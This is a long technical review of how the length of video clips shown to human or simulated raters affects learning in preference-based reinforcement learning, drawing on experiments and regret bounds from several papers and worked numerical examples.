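Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games, and their paid raters answered in three to five seconds. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, answering time rose roughly in line with clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest clips for which this was true.

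The rule makes sense together with another of their observations, that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame (a frame is a single image). Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a rater needs 3.6 seconds to compare any two clips of up to 1.5 seconds, and 2.4 times the clip length for anything longer:

| Clip length | Time per answer | Labels per hour | Footage judged per hour |
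|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3.6 s | 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| 0.5 s | 3.6 s | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1.5 s | 3.6 s | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| 3 s | 7.2 s | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 6 s | 14.4 s | 250 | 50 minutes |

The best clip length for this rater is 1.5 seconds. Up to that length, she gives 1,000 labels an hour, and longer clips make each label more useful. Beyond it, she gets through 50 minutes of footage an hour regardless of clip length, and longer clips make each minute less useful.

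The choice is harder if raters still need time to understand the situation in longer clips. Suppose each answer takes 2 seconds plus 1.5 times the clip length. Lengthening clips from 1.5 to 3 seconds then gives 31% more footage per hour but 35% fewer labels. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly a clip's value grows with its length. Christiano and colleagues didn't publish figures for that growth or answering times for different lengths, so other researchers can't check whether the same length was right for every task.

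### Single frames and a confusing game

Christiano and colleagues published one test of clip length. On the robot tasks, they trained agents on comparisons of single frames instead of clips, with 700 labels and five runs per task. Performance differed greatly from that of agents trained on clips, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They left out the Atari games because the reward model for those takes several consecutive frames as input.

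An oracle supplied the labels in this test, so confused raters can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the labels covered much less behaviour when the clips were single frames. The normal clips contained 15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task, so 700 comparisons covered between 21,000 and 84,000 steps, compared with 1,400 for single frames. The test supports the claim that longer clips help more per label, but it doesn't show whether they help less per frame. People might do even worse than the oracle with single frames, because a still image of Walker doesn't show how fast it is moving.

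In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to learn to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge. Agents trained on the oracle's labels learned more slowly than agents trained on the true reward but eventually performed about as well. This fits the explanation, since the oracle only has to add up points. But the human result comes from a single run, and the raters may also have made mistakes or disagreed with one another. A run with longer clips would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

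### More events, but only one label

Knox and colleagues describe a trade-off that could explain why longer clips help more per clip but less per frame. A longer clip contains more events and combinations of events, so its label carries information about more of the task. But the learner has to infer which of those events led to the label, a problem known as credit assignment.

Another invented example shows both effects. Suppose Walker stumbles about once in 200 time steps, and each stumble costs 3 points of reward. The reward at every step also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rater who never makes mistakes compares a clip that contains one stumble with a clip that contains none:

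| Clip length | Clips with at least one stumble | Chance that the clip with the stumble loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5% | 91% |
| 50 steps | 22% | 73% |
| 200 steps | 63% | 62% |

In 10-step clips, a stumble usually decides the rater's answer, but only 1 clip in 20 contains one. Most 200-step clips contain a stumble, but so much else in the clip affects the answer that the label is only a little better than a coin toss as evidence about stumbling. The learner then needs many labels to learn that stumbles are bad, even though the rater made no errors.

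Short clips have a further problem in tasks where the reward comes at the end. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the reward in a task where a robot arm picks an object out of a bin, and nearly all of it came when the arm completed the task. The usual oracle, which adds up rewards, would score two short clips from the beginning or middle almost the same, even if one showed the arm reaching for the object and the other showed it moving away. Cho and colleagues found that regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, was spread much more evenly over the task. So if people judge by regret, short clips may be more useful than tests with that oracle suggest.

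### A test with seven lengths

Knox and colleagues ran a fuller test of clip length on 30 small grid tasks, random variations on their delivery game. (The number is 30 in the text but 100 in the captions on the results.) They used clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps. Each clip started from a random square and continued with random moves. For each length, the researchers created datasets of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons.

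All the labels came from simulated raters. One judged clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip, and another judged them by regret. Each labelled the clips once without errors and once with random errors at the rate its preference model predicts. The learner always assumed the same preference model as the rater. The researchers counted the tasks in which the learned reward led to near-optimal driving, meaning a score above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

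To measure the effect of length, they used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two orderings. It is 1 if every increase in length improves the success rate, −1 if every increase lowers it, and around 0 if there is no pattern. They calculated it for each of the seven dataset sizes, using five of the lengths (1, 2, 3, 10 and 20), and averaged the results:

| Rater's preference model | Labels | Average correlation | p-value | Size of the effect, judged from the plots |
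|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Without errors | 0.80 | 0.016 | Large |
| Partial return | With errors | 0.51 | 0.016 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | Without errors | 0.25 | 0.219 | None visible |
| Regret | With errors | 0.47 | 0.016 | Minor |

Three of the four correlations are statistically significant. A p-value of 0.016 is the lowest this test can produce from seven numbers, and it means the correlation was positive for every dataset size. But Kendall's tau measures only how consistently success rises with clip length, not how much it rises, so values of 0.51 and 0.47 can correspond to effects of different sizes.

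Length mattered most for partial return without errors because comparing one-step clips then reveals only the order of the rewards, not their relative sizes. Suppose a driver loses 1 point on a plain square, none on a square with a coin, and 3 on a square with a roadblock. Comparing one-step clips reveals that the coin is better than the plain square and the roadblock is worse, but not whether the coin is worth driving through the roadblock to reach. Two-step clips can settle this, because driving over the coin and roadblock squares loses 3 points and driving over two plain squares loses 2, so the rater prefers the plain squares.

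If the rater makes errors, one-step clips can also show how large a difference is, because she makes fewer errors when it is larger. This may be why length mattered less with noisy labels. A rater who judges by regret already considers a move's consequences, so even her judgment of a one-step clip contains information about what comes later.

With error-free labels, regret led to more successes than partial return at the shorter clip lengths, but the two were about equal at 20 steps. Very short clips are therefore a poor choice if people judge by partial return, but if they judge by regret, as the answers of Knox and colleagues' participants suggest they do, clip length matters much less.

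The grid tasks also make long clips look better than they might elsewhere. The learned reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as coins and roadblocks. Working out how much each of 20 steps contributed to a label is much easier with a few unknown weights than with a neural network that can give every posture of a robot its own reward. The researchers also used the same number of labels for each clip length, so 3,000 comparisons covered 6,000 moves with one-step clips and 120,000 with 20-step clips. A person would have needed far more time to watch the longer clips.

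### The same labels or the same footage?

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) also compared clip lengths using equal numbers of labels. They trained agents to satisfy several raters with conflicting aims. On a version of Cheetah, a simulated robot task, each of two simulated raters gave 300 labels for clips of 50, 35 or 1 time steps, and the researchers ran the test five times at each length. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

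Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer clips may give the reward model more context. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because their reward model scores each moment separately and their simulated raters add up known rewards. Coverage is again a simpler explanation, since 300 comparisons cover 30,000 steps with the longest clips and 600 with the shortest. The early lead of the shorter clips is harder to explain, though easier credit assignment may have helped.

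Assmus and colleagues instead held the total amount of footage equal, which is closer to holding raters' time equal once clips are long enough. They argue that many short comparisons then give more information than a few long ones. Comparing two 1,000-step recordings yields at most one bit, while cutting the same footage into 20 pairs of 50-step clips can yield up to 20 bits.

But very short clips have a cost in their model as well, because the rater's answer depends partly on her guess about how the agent would carry on. The shorter the clip, the more that guess matters. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved a limit on the error in estimating a policy's average return from clips:

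error ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2 / δ) / N) + γ^(L − 1) × ν

Here L is the clip length in steps, N is the number of steps the rater can watch between policy updates, and ν is the largest possible error in her guess about the future. The discount factor γ sets how much less each later reward counts, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term grows with L because the same footage makes fewer clips. The second term shrinks with L because she is guessing about rewards further in the future, which count for less.

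For example, take γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, which means that the rater's guess can be off by half the largest possible return:

| Clip length | Limit on the error, 1,000 steps watched | Limit on the error, 10,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4.64 | 3.71 |
| 10 steps | 3.86 | 2.54 |
| 20 steps | 3.39 | 1.53 |
| 30 steps | 3.56 | 1.29 |
| 50 steps | 4.32 | 1.39 |

Of these lengths, 20 steps is best with the small budget and 30 with the large one. With plenty of footage, having fewer clips does less harm, so it is better to make them longer and rely less on the rater's guess.

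Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They trained agents on Half Cheetah with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best clip length rose steadily with the budget. But their method doesn't fit a reward model and uses 50 answers per pair, so the best lengths may not apply to the usual method.

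Their formula also leaves out many of the errors that human raters could make. It assumes that the rater adds up the rewards perfectly, whether a clip has 5 steps or 500, and that her guess about the future is equally good after both. A real rater may forget the start of a long clip, which would favour shorter clips than the formula implies. After a very short clip, she may have little idea what the robot is doing and therefore guess badly, which would favour longer ones.

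### Why so many studies use 50 steps

Fifty steps is a common clip length in simulated experiments. White and colleagues used it for Walker and Quadruped, Adikari and colleagues use it by default, and Metz and colleagues used clips of up to 50 steps on all ten of their tasks. Metz and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues as a precedent for learning from clips, but Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length in seconds, based on how long people took to answer. On their robot tasks, 50 steps would have lasted from 1.25 to 5 seconds, a difference that a human rater would notice but that doesn't affect an oracle.

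Few researchers give evidence for the clip length they use. Adikari and colleagues compared theirs with two shorter lengths but not with any longer ones, and Assmus and colleagues tested eight lengths on one task. Knox and colleagues used three-step clips in the rest of their experiments, although their test suggests that longer clips would have helped the partial-return model. Lee and colleagues studied how to pick pairs and when to ask for labels, and note that they never paired clips of different lengths.

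Some behaviour takes much longer than 50 steps to recognise. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) includes 118 human preferences between whole drives of 2,040 to 12,407 steps in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, from an experiment on aggressive and timid driving. The researchers measured how well various reward functions agreed with these preferences, both on whole drives and on shorter pieces of them. Pieces of at least 500 steps gave similar results to whole drives. The reward functions used overtaking and collisions as features, and a 50-step piece may easily contain neither. The people judged only whole drives, though, so the result doesn't show that they would have given the same answers after watching 500 steps.

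The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* calls choosing the best clip length challenging. It suggests letting raters set and adjust the length, or letting the agent change it according to how detailed the feedback needs to be. The first option is attractive because raters know when they are confused, but they don't know how hard it will be for the learner to divide a label among the steps of a clip. They may therefore choose clips that are comfortable to judge but too long to learn from.

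### Do raters become less consistent?

Researchers have hardly measured how clip length affects consistency. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people the same robot behaviour in clips of different lengths and checked how well their preferences agreed. The older evidence is mostly remarks by Christiano and colleagues, who found that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

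The closest recent evidence comes from a different task. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators looked for failures in 914 robot videos, and each video went through two independent rounds of annotation. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

| Video length | Agreement on whether there was a failure | Agreement on how severe it was |
|---|---|---|
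| Up to 15 s | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 15 to 40 s | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 40 to 80 s | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Over 80 s | 0.63 | 0.46 |

(The figures for severity use alpha instead of kappa.) Agreement fell steadily as the videos got longer, possibly because people miss more in long videos. But the longer videos may also have shown harder tasks, and finding failures is different from choosing the better of two clips, since a rater who overlooks a small collision may still prefer the right clip. Even the shortest group includes videos ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' clips, so the study can't show what happens between one second and five.

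Full recordings of a robot task seem hard for people to compare. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, 12 people compared full recordings of a robot arm. They sometimes missed details and took about 26 seconds per pair on average, while the paid raters with short clips took three to five seconds. The 12 people didn't compare shorter clips of the arm, so the task and their lack of practice could also explain the difference.

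Raters probably become more consistent at first, as they get enough context to understand the scene, and then less consistent once there is too much to remember. Simulated raters that follow the Bradley-Terry model instead tend to become more consistent as clips get longer, because differences in return add up. If B's return is 0.2 higher than C's in one clip, and B keeps gaining at the same rate in a clip four times as long, the difference grows to 0.8 and the chance of choosing B rises from 55% to 69%. Experiments with these simulated raters therefore include a benefit of longer clips but not the effect of forgetting.

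The same effect would complicate a study with people. If raters agreed more often on ten-second clips than on two-second clips, the reason could be that the two clips in each longer pair differed more from each other. Researchers would need to compare short and long pairs with similar differences between their clips, or at least report agreement separately for close and clear pairs.

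## Why does the best clip length depend on the kind of label?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how much an agent gains when a rater labels an episode in several pieces instead of all at once. The gain can be very large if each label is a thumbs up or down, but it is close to zero if each label is a number.

### One episode, many clips

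An episode lasts H time steps, and the program cuts it into m clips of equal length. With m = 1 the rater gives one label for the whole episode, and with m = H she labels every single step. Du and colleagues studied two kinds of label:

- A thumbs label is up or down. The chance of a thumbs up is 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), where R is the clip's return.
- A sum label is the clip's return plus noise, with a separate random error for every step.

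A thumbs label is a rating with two classes. For clips of any length, the boundary between the classes is a return of 0, where the rater is equally likely to give either answer. Sum labels have no exact human counterpart because people don't add up rewards in their heads, but a numerical rating that the program treats as a return is close to one.

The measure of success is cumulative regret, the reward that the agent loses while it learns. If the best policy would earn 10 points per episode and the agent's first three policies earn 4, 7 and 9 on average, its cumulative regret so far is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. (Knox and colleagues used "regret" for the shortfall within one clip, as a theory of what raters judge. Here it scores the learning algorithm, and the rater judges by return.)

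### When the answer is almost certain

Suppose the agent earns 0.1 at every step. The logistic curve then gives these chances of a thumbs up:

| Clip length | Return | Chance of a thumbs up | Slope of the curve | Chance if the agent earned 0.11 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 75.0% |
| 50 steps | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 99.6% |
| 100 steps | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 99.998% |

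The slope shows how much the answers change when the return changes slightly. With 10-step clips, an agent that improves by a tenth gets about two fewer thumbs down in every 100 labels. With 100-step clips, it gets about three fewer in every 100,000, so the labels give almost no evidence of the improvement. The labels also barely change at the other end of the curve, where every clip gets a thumbs down.

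Du and colleagues proved an upper limit on the regret of their algorithm for thumbs labels. The algorithm fits a reward to the labels so far, adds random noise where the evidence is thin, and follows the best policy for that noisy reward, so it keeps trying behaviour it is unsure about. The limit contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward possible in one step. For long clips, the slope shrinks roughly like exp(−H × r_max / m), and the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as the slope shrinks. The 2 appears because the error in an estimate depends on the square root of the number of labels. With 100 steps and an r_max of 0.1, the factor is 148 for one label per episode, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. Going on to 100 one-step clips only lowers it to 1.05, so most of the gain comes from the first few cuts.

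A better algorithm can't avoid this cost. For any algorithm, some tasks force a regret of at least the order of

exp((1/2 − c) × H × r_max / m) × √(S × A × m × K)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The constant c can be as close to 0 as one likes, provided K is large enough. The proof uses tasks in which the right first action leads to a state that pays r_max at every later step, and any other action leads to a state that pays slightly less. If the lesser state pays 10% less and the rater labels whole 100-step episodes, she gives a thumbs down to about 5 in 100,000 good episodes and 12 in 100,000 worse ones. If she labels ten clips per episode, the rates are 27% and 29%, and each episode yields ten answers.

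These are worst cases because the returns are as large as possible. If rewards and penalties roughly cancel within a clip, even a long clip can have a return near 0, where the curve is steepest.

The experiments used a small task with 9 states, 5 actions and episodes of 100 steps. Good states gave a reward of 0.5 and bad ones gave −0.5. The best action led to a good state 90% of the time, and every other action led to a bad one 90% of the time. Du and colleagues tried nine values of m, the number of clips per episode, from 1 to 100, with 20 runs of 30,000 episodes each. Regret fell rapidly as m rose, and it increased very sharply when m dropped from 20 to 1.

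An agent that picks actions at random in this task has an average return of about −24 per episode, so almost every whole-episode label is a thumbs down. If the rater labels five-step clips instead, about a quarter get a thumbs up. The formula predicts the size of the effect poorly here, because its factor rises from 3.5 with 20 clips to 72 billion with one, while an agent can't lose more than 100 points in an episode. The lower bound for whole-episode labels applies to this task only after more than 10²¹ episodes.

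### Why the number of clips hardly matters for sums

Sum labels don't flatten out, because a return of 10 and a return of 9 differ by 1 whatever the length of the clip. But labels for longer clips contain more noise. Suppose every step earns the same unknown reward, and the rater's error at each step is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The label for a 50-step clip is 50 times the reward plus noise of about 7 (the square root of 50), so dividing it by 50 gives the reward with a typical error of 0.14. If the rater labels the 50 steps one by one, the average of her 50 labels also has a typical error of 0.14.

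When the steps earn different rewards, one total can't show what each step earned, but the agent doesn't always need to know this because it is trying to maximise the total for an episode. Du and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret grows with √(H × K) and depends on m at most logarithmically. They explain that with more clips the agent gets more labels, but each label contributes less to the estimate of an episode's return, and the two effects cancel. In their test, with 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes per run, regret was almost the same for small numbers of clips and slightly lower for large ones.

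Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) had already studied agents that see only the total for each episode, in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. Du and colleagues tightened that paper's upper bound on regret by a factor of √H. A fair comparison required this, because a loose bound for m = 1 would have made shorter clips look better than they are.

The cancellation depends on how a rater's error grows with clip length. If her error were the same size for every label, long clips would be better, because one 50-step label would give the reward per step to within 0.02, compared with 0.14 for 50 one-step labels. If her error grew in proportion to clip length, short clips would be much better, because the 50-step label would be off by 1 per step.

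In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) allow errors of that larger kind. They study learning from a fixed set of recordings and assume only that each label is right on average and lies between 0 and H, the range of possible returns. The number of recordings needed then grows with the fourth power of H, compared with a known lower limit of the third power when the agent sees the reward at every step. For 100-step episodes, the extra factor is 100. Ren and Xie attribute this to combining H rewards into one number, but the difference in the size of the permitted errors probably explains why Du and colleagues found no such increase.

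Other results suggest that totals are often enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed how to turn recordings labelled only with totals into recordings with a reward at each step. The conversion loses essentially nothing except factors that grow as a power of H, so the result does not rule out the extra factor of H. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that explore, as long as a single distribution of experience can cover whatever the candidate policies might do.

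But they also found tasks in which learning from totals takes far more episodes. Episodes in these tasks last only two steps, and the reward is a nonlinear function of d features instead of a weighted sum. The number of episodes an agent needs grows with d² if it sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Neural-network reward models aren't weighted sums either, so the cancellation may not hold for them.

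### From tables to features

Du and colleagues assume that the program learns a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so what the program learns in one state carries over to others. Regret from thumbs labels still contains the factor exp(H × r_max / 2m), and regret from sum labels still hardly depends on m.

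The main test task had 30 states, 6 actions and episodes of 24 steps. Two actions gave a reward of 0.1 and the other four gave none. Different versions of the experiment split each episode into 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24 clips, and each version ran 20 times, mostly for 20,000 episodes. With thumbs labels, regret fell substantially as the number of clips rose, but with sum labels it changed only mildly.

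Shorter clips mean more labels, which is a simpler explanation for the gain from thumbs labels in this test than the flat part of the curve. An agent that gets 24 labels per episode receives 480,000 over the whole run, while an agent that gets one receives 20,000. One-step labels also show directly which action earned the reward. The flat part of the curve can't explain much of the gain, because even a perfect 24-step episode has a return of only 2.4, which gets a thumbs up 92% of the time, and the exponential factor only falls from 3.3 with one clip to 1.05 with 24. (The lower bound that Liu and colleagues proved doesn't cover this task, because it assumes an r_max of at least 0.5.) Shorter clips also meant more labels in the experiments by Du and colleagues, where 100 clips per episode gave 100 times as many labels as one. Both papers acknowledge that human answers have a cost, but regret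 doesn't include it.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether clips should all have the same length. In their upper limit on regret, a clip of L steps adds

exp(L × r_max) + 2 + exp(−L × r_max)

to a sum over the clips in each episode. This cost rises ever more steeply with L, so one long clip can outweigh several short ones. For a 24-step episode with an r_max of 0.5, four clips of 6 steps give a sum of 89, while three clips of 3 steps and one of 15 give 1,830. With an r_max of 0.1, as in their experiments, the sums are 17.5 and 19.0. For a given number of clips, equal lengths always give the smallest sum.

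In their tests with four and six clips per episode, equal-length clips again had the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. But each version cut every episode at the same time steps. Cutting where a robot starts and finishes a stumble might work better, a possibility Liu and colleagues leave open. Du and colleagues motivate the model with a driving example in which raters judge passing an intersection, reversing and parking, which rarely take the same amount of time.

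### How longer clips can first help and then hurt

If people have to supply the labels, the useful question is how much each label teaches the program. Here is a simplified calculation that comes from neither paper. Suppose the program has only one thing to learn, a reward of 0.1 that the agent earns at every step. The information in one thumbs label is then

information = L² × slope

where L is the clip length. (This is the Fisher information, and the squared error of a good estimate is about 1 divided by the total information.) Length enters as a square because a small change in the reward per step changes the clip's return L times as much. The slope pulls the other way:

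| Clip length | Slope | Information per label | Information per 100 steps watched | Labels needed for a typical error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.249 | 0.25 | 25 | 40,100 |
| 5 steps | 0.235 | 5.9 | 118 | 1,702 |
| 10 steps | 0.197 | 20 | 197 | 509 |
| 20 steps | 0.105 | 42 | 210 | 238 |
| 50 steps | 0.0066 | 17 | 33 | 602 |
| 100 steps | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22,028 |

Very short clips are poor because a single step changes the rater's answer so little. Very long ones are poor because her answer is a foregone conclusion. (The last figure is only a rough guide, since just one of those 22,028 labels would be a thumbs down.)

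Information per label peaks at a clip length of about 24 steps, and information per step watched peaks at about 15. Between those lengths, a longer clip gives more information per label but less per step. Christiano and colleagues reported the same pattern for their comparisons. Which column matters depends on whether the budget limits the number of labels, as in the length experiment by Knox and colleagues, or the amount of footage watched.

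The peaks move with the size of the reward. If the agent earned 0.2 per step, they would come at 12 and 8 steps. A rater who responds more sharply to the same difference in behaviour has a steeper curve, so the unit of reward in this model depends on the rater as well as the task. A more discerning rater should therefore label shorter clips, if she gives thumbs labels the way the model assumes.

The calculation treats every step as the same, so it leaves out credit assignment. If clips mixed strides and stumbles, long ones would do worse than the table shows.

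### What changes with comparisons

For comparisons, the logistic curve is applied to the difference between the two clips' returns instead of a single return. If one clip earns 0.1 more per step than the other, the table applies unchanged, with that clip's lead in place of the return. If both clips earn 0.1 per step, their returns are equal at any length, so the comparison is always at the steepest part of the curve. Two 100-step clips of competent walking can therefore make a useful pair, although each on its own would be almost certain to get a thumbs up.

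Two clips from the same policy usually differ by chance, and chance differences grow more slowly with clip length than consistent ones. If the reward varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total rewards of two 50-step clips typically differ by 1, and those of two 200-step clips by 2. A trained robot consistently outperforms an untrained one, so comparing them soon becomes pointless as the clips get longer.

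*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this reasoning for language models. It traces the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed to pairs with a large gap in reward. If a program always compares new answers with those of the original, untrained model, the new ones nearly always win, and the program learns little about how to improve them further. The paper's method updates the comparison model in stages so that it stays close to the current model, and the number of comparisons needed grows only as a power of the reward range. In the paper's tests, a model whose answers were always compared with the original model's improved little between the second and third rounds. For a robot, the equivalent would be to pair new clips with other recent ones. Christiano and colleagues' rule, which picks pairs on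 which several reward models disagree, should also avoid most pairs with an obvious winner.

Theorems about comparing whole recordings can obscure this problem. Ren and Xie found that learning from comparisons takes about as many recordings as learning from totals, apart from constants that depend on the choice model over the full range of returns. A flat curve would increase the number of recordings needed through those constants. Chen, Jia and colleagues scale every episode's return to lie between 0 and 1, so two episodes can never be far apart on the curve.

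Most control experiments can't show the problem either, because an oracle that always picks the higher return doesn't follow the logistic curve.

### Raters who judge by other rules

The exponential growth in the number of thumbs labels needed for longer clips depends on raters judging a clip's total reward against a fixed boundary. A rater asked whether a clip shows good walking might judge its average quality instead, and give the same answer for 10 steps and 100 steps of the same gait. Her curve wouldn't flatten as clips got longer, so the exponential growth would disappear. Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their theories only on simulated labels, so their results aren't evidence of which rule people follow.

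A stricter rater, who gives a thumbs up only if every step is right, could make long clips even worse than the theory predicts. Ren and Xie proved that when each recording gets one label, the number of recordings needed to learn to satisfy such a rule can double with every extra step. In their hardest tasks, learning a reasonable policy takes at least 256 recordings when the episode has 10 steps and about 262,000 when it has 20. Nearly every recording contains a mistake, so nearly every label is a thumbs down, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

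The models also leave out the rater's time. Suppose a 100-step episode lasts five seconds and each label takes two more seconds after viewing. Labeling the whole episode once then takes 7 seconds, labeling five 20-step clips takes 15, and labeling each step separately takes 205. Given the information figures in the table, clips of about 20 steps yield the most information per second of the rater's time, and one-step clips yield only slightly more than whole episodes.

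Even that assumes the labeler can judge a one-step clip as reliably as a twenty-step clip. Both models use the same curve for every clip length, but the curve would change if very short clips lacked context or if she forgot parts of long ones.
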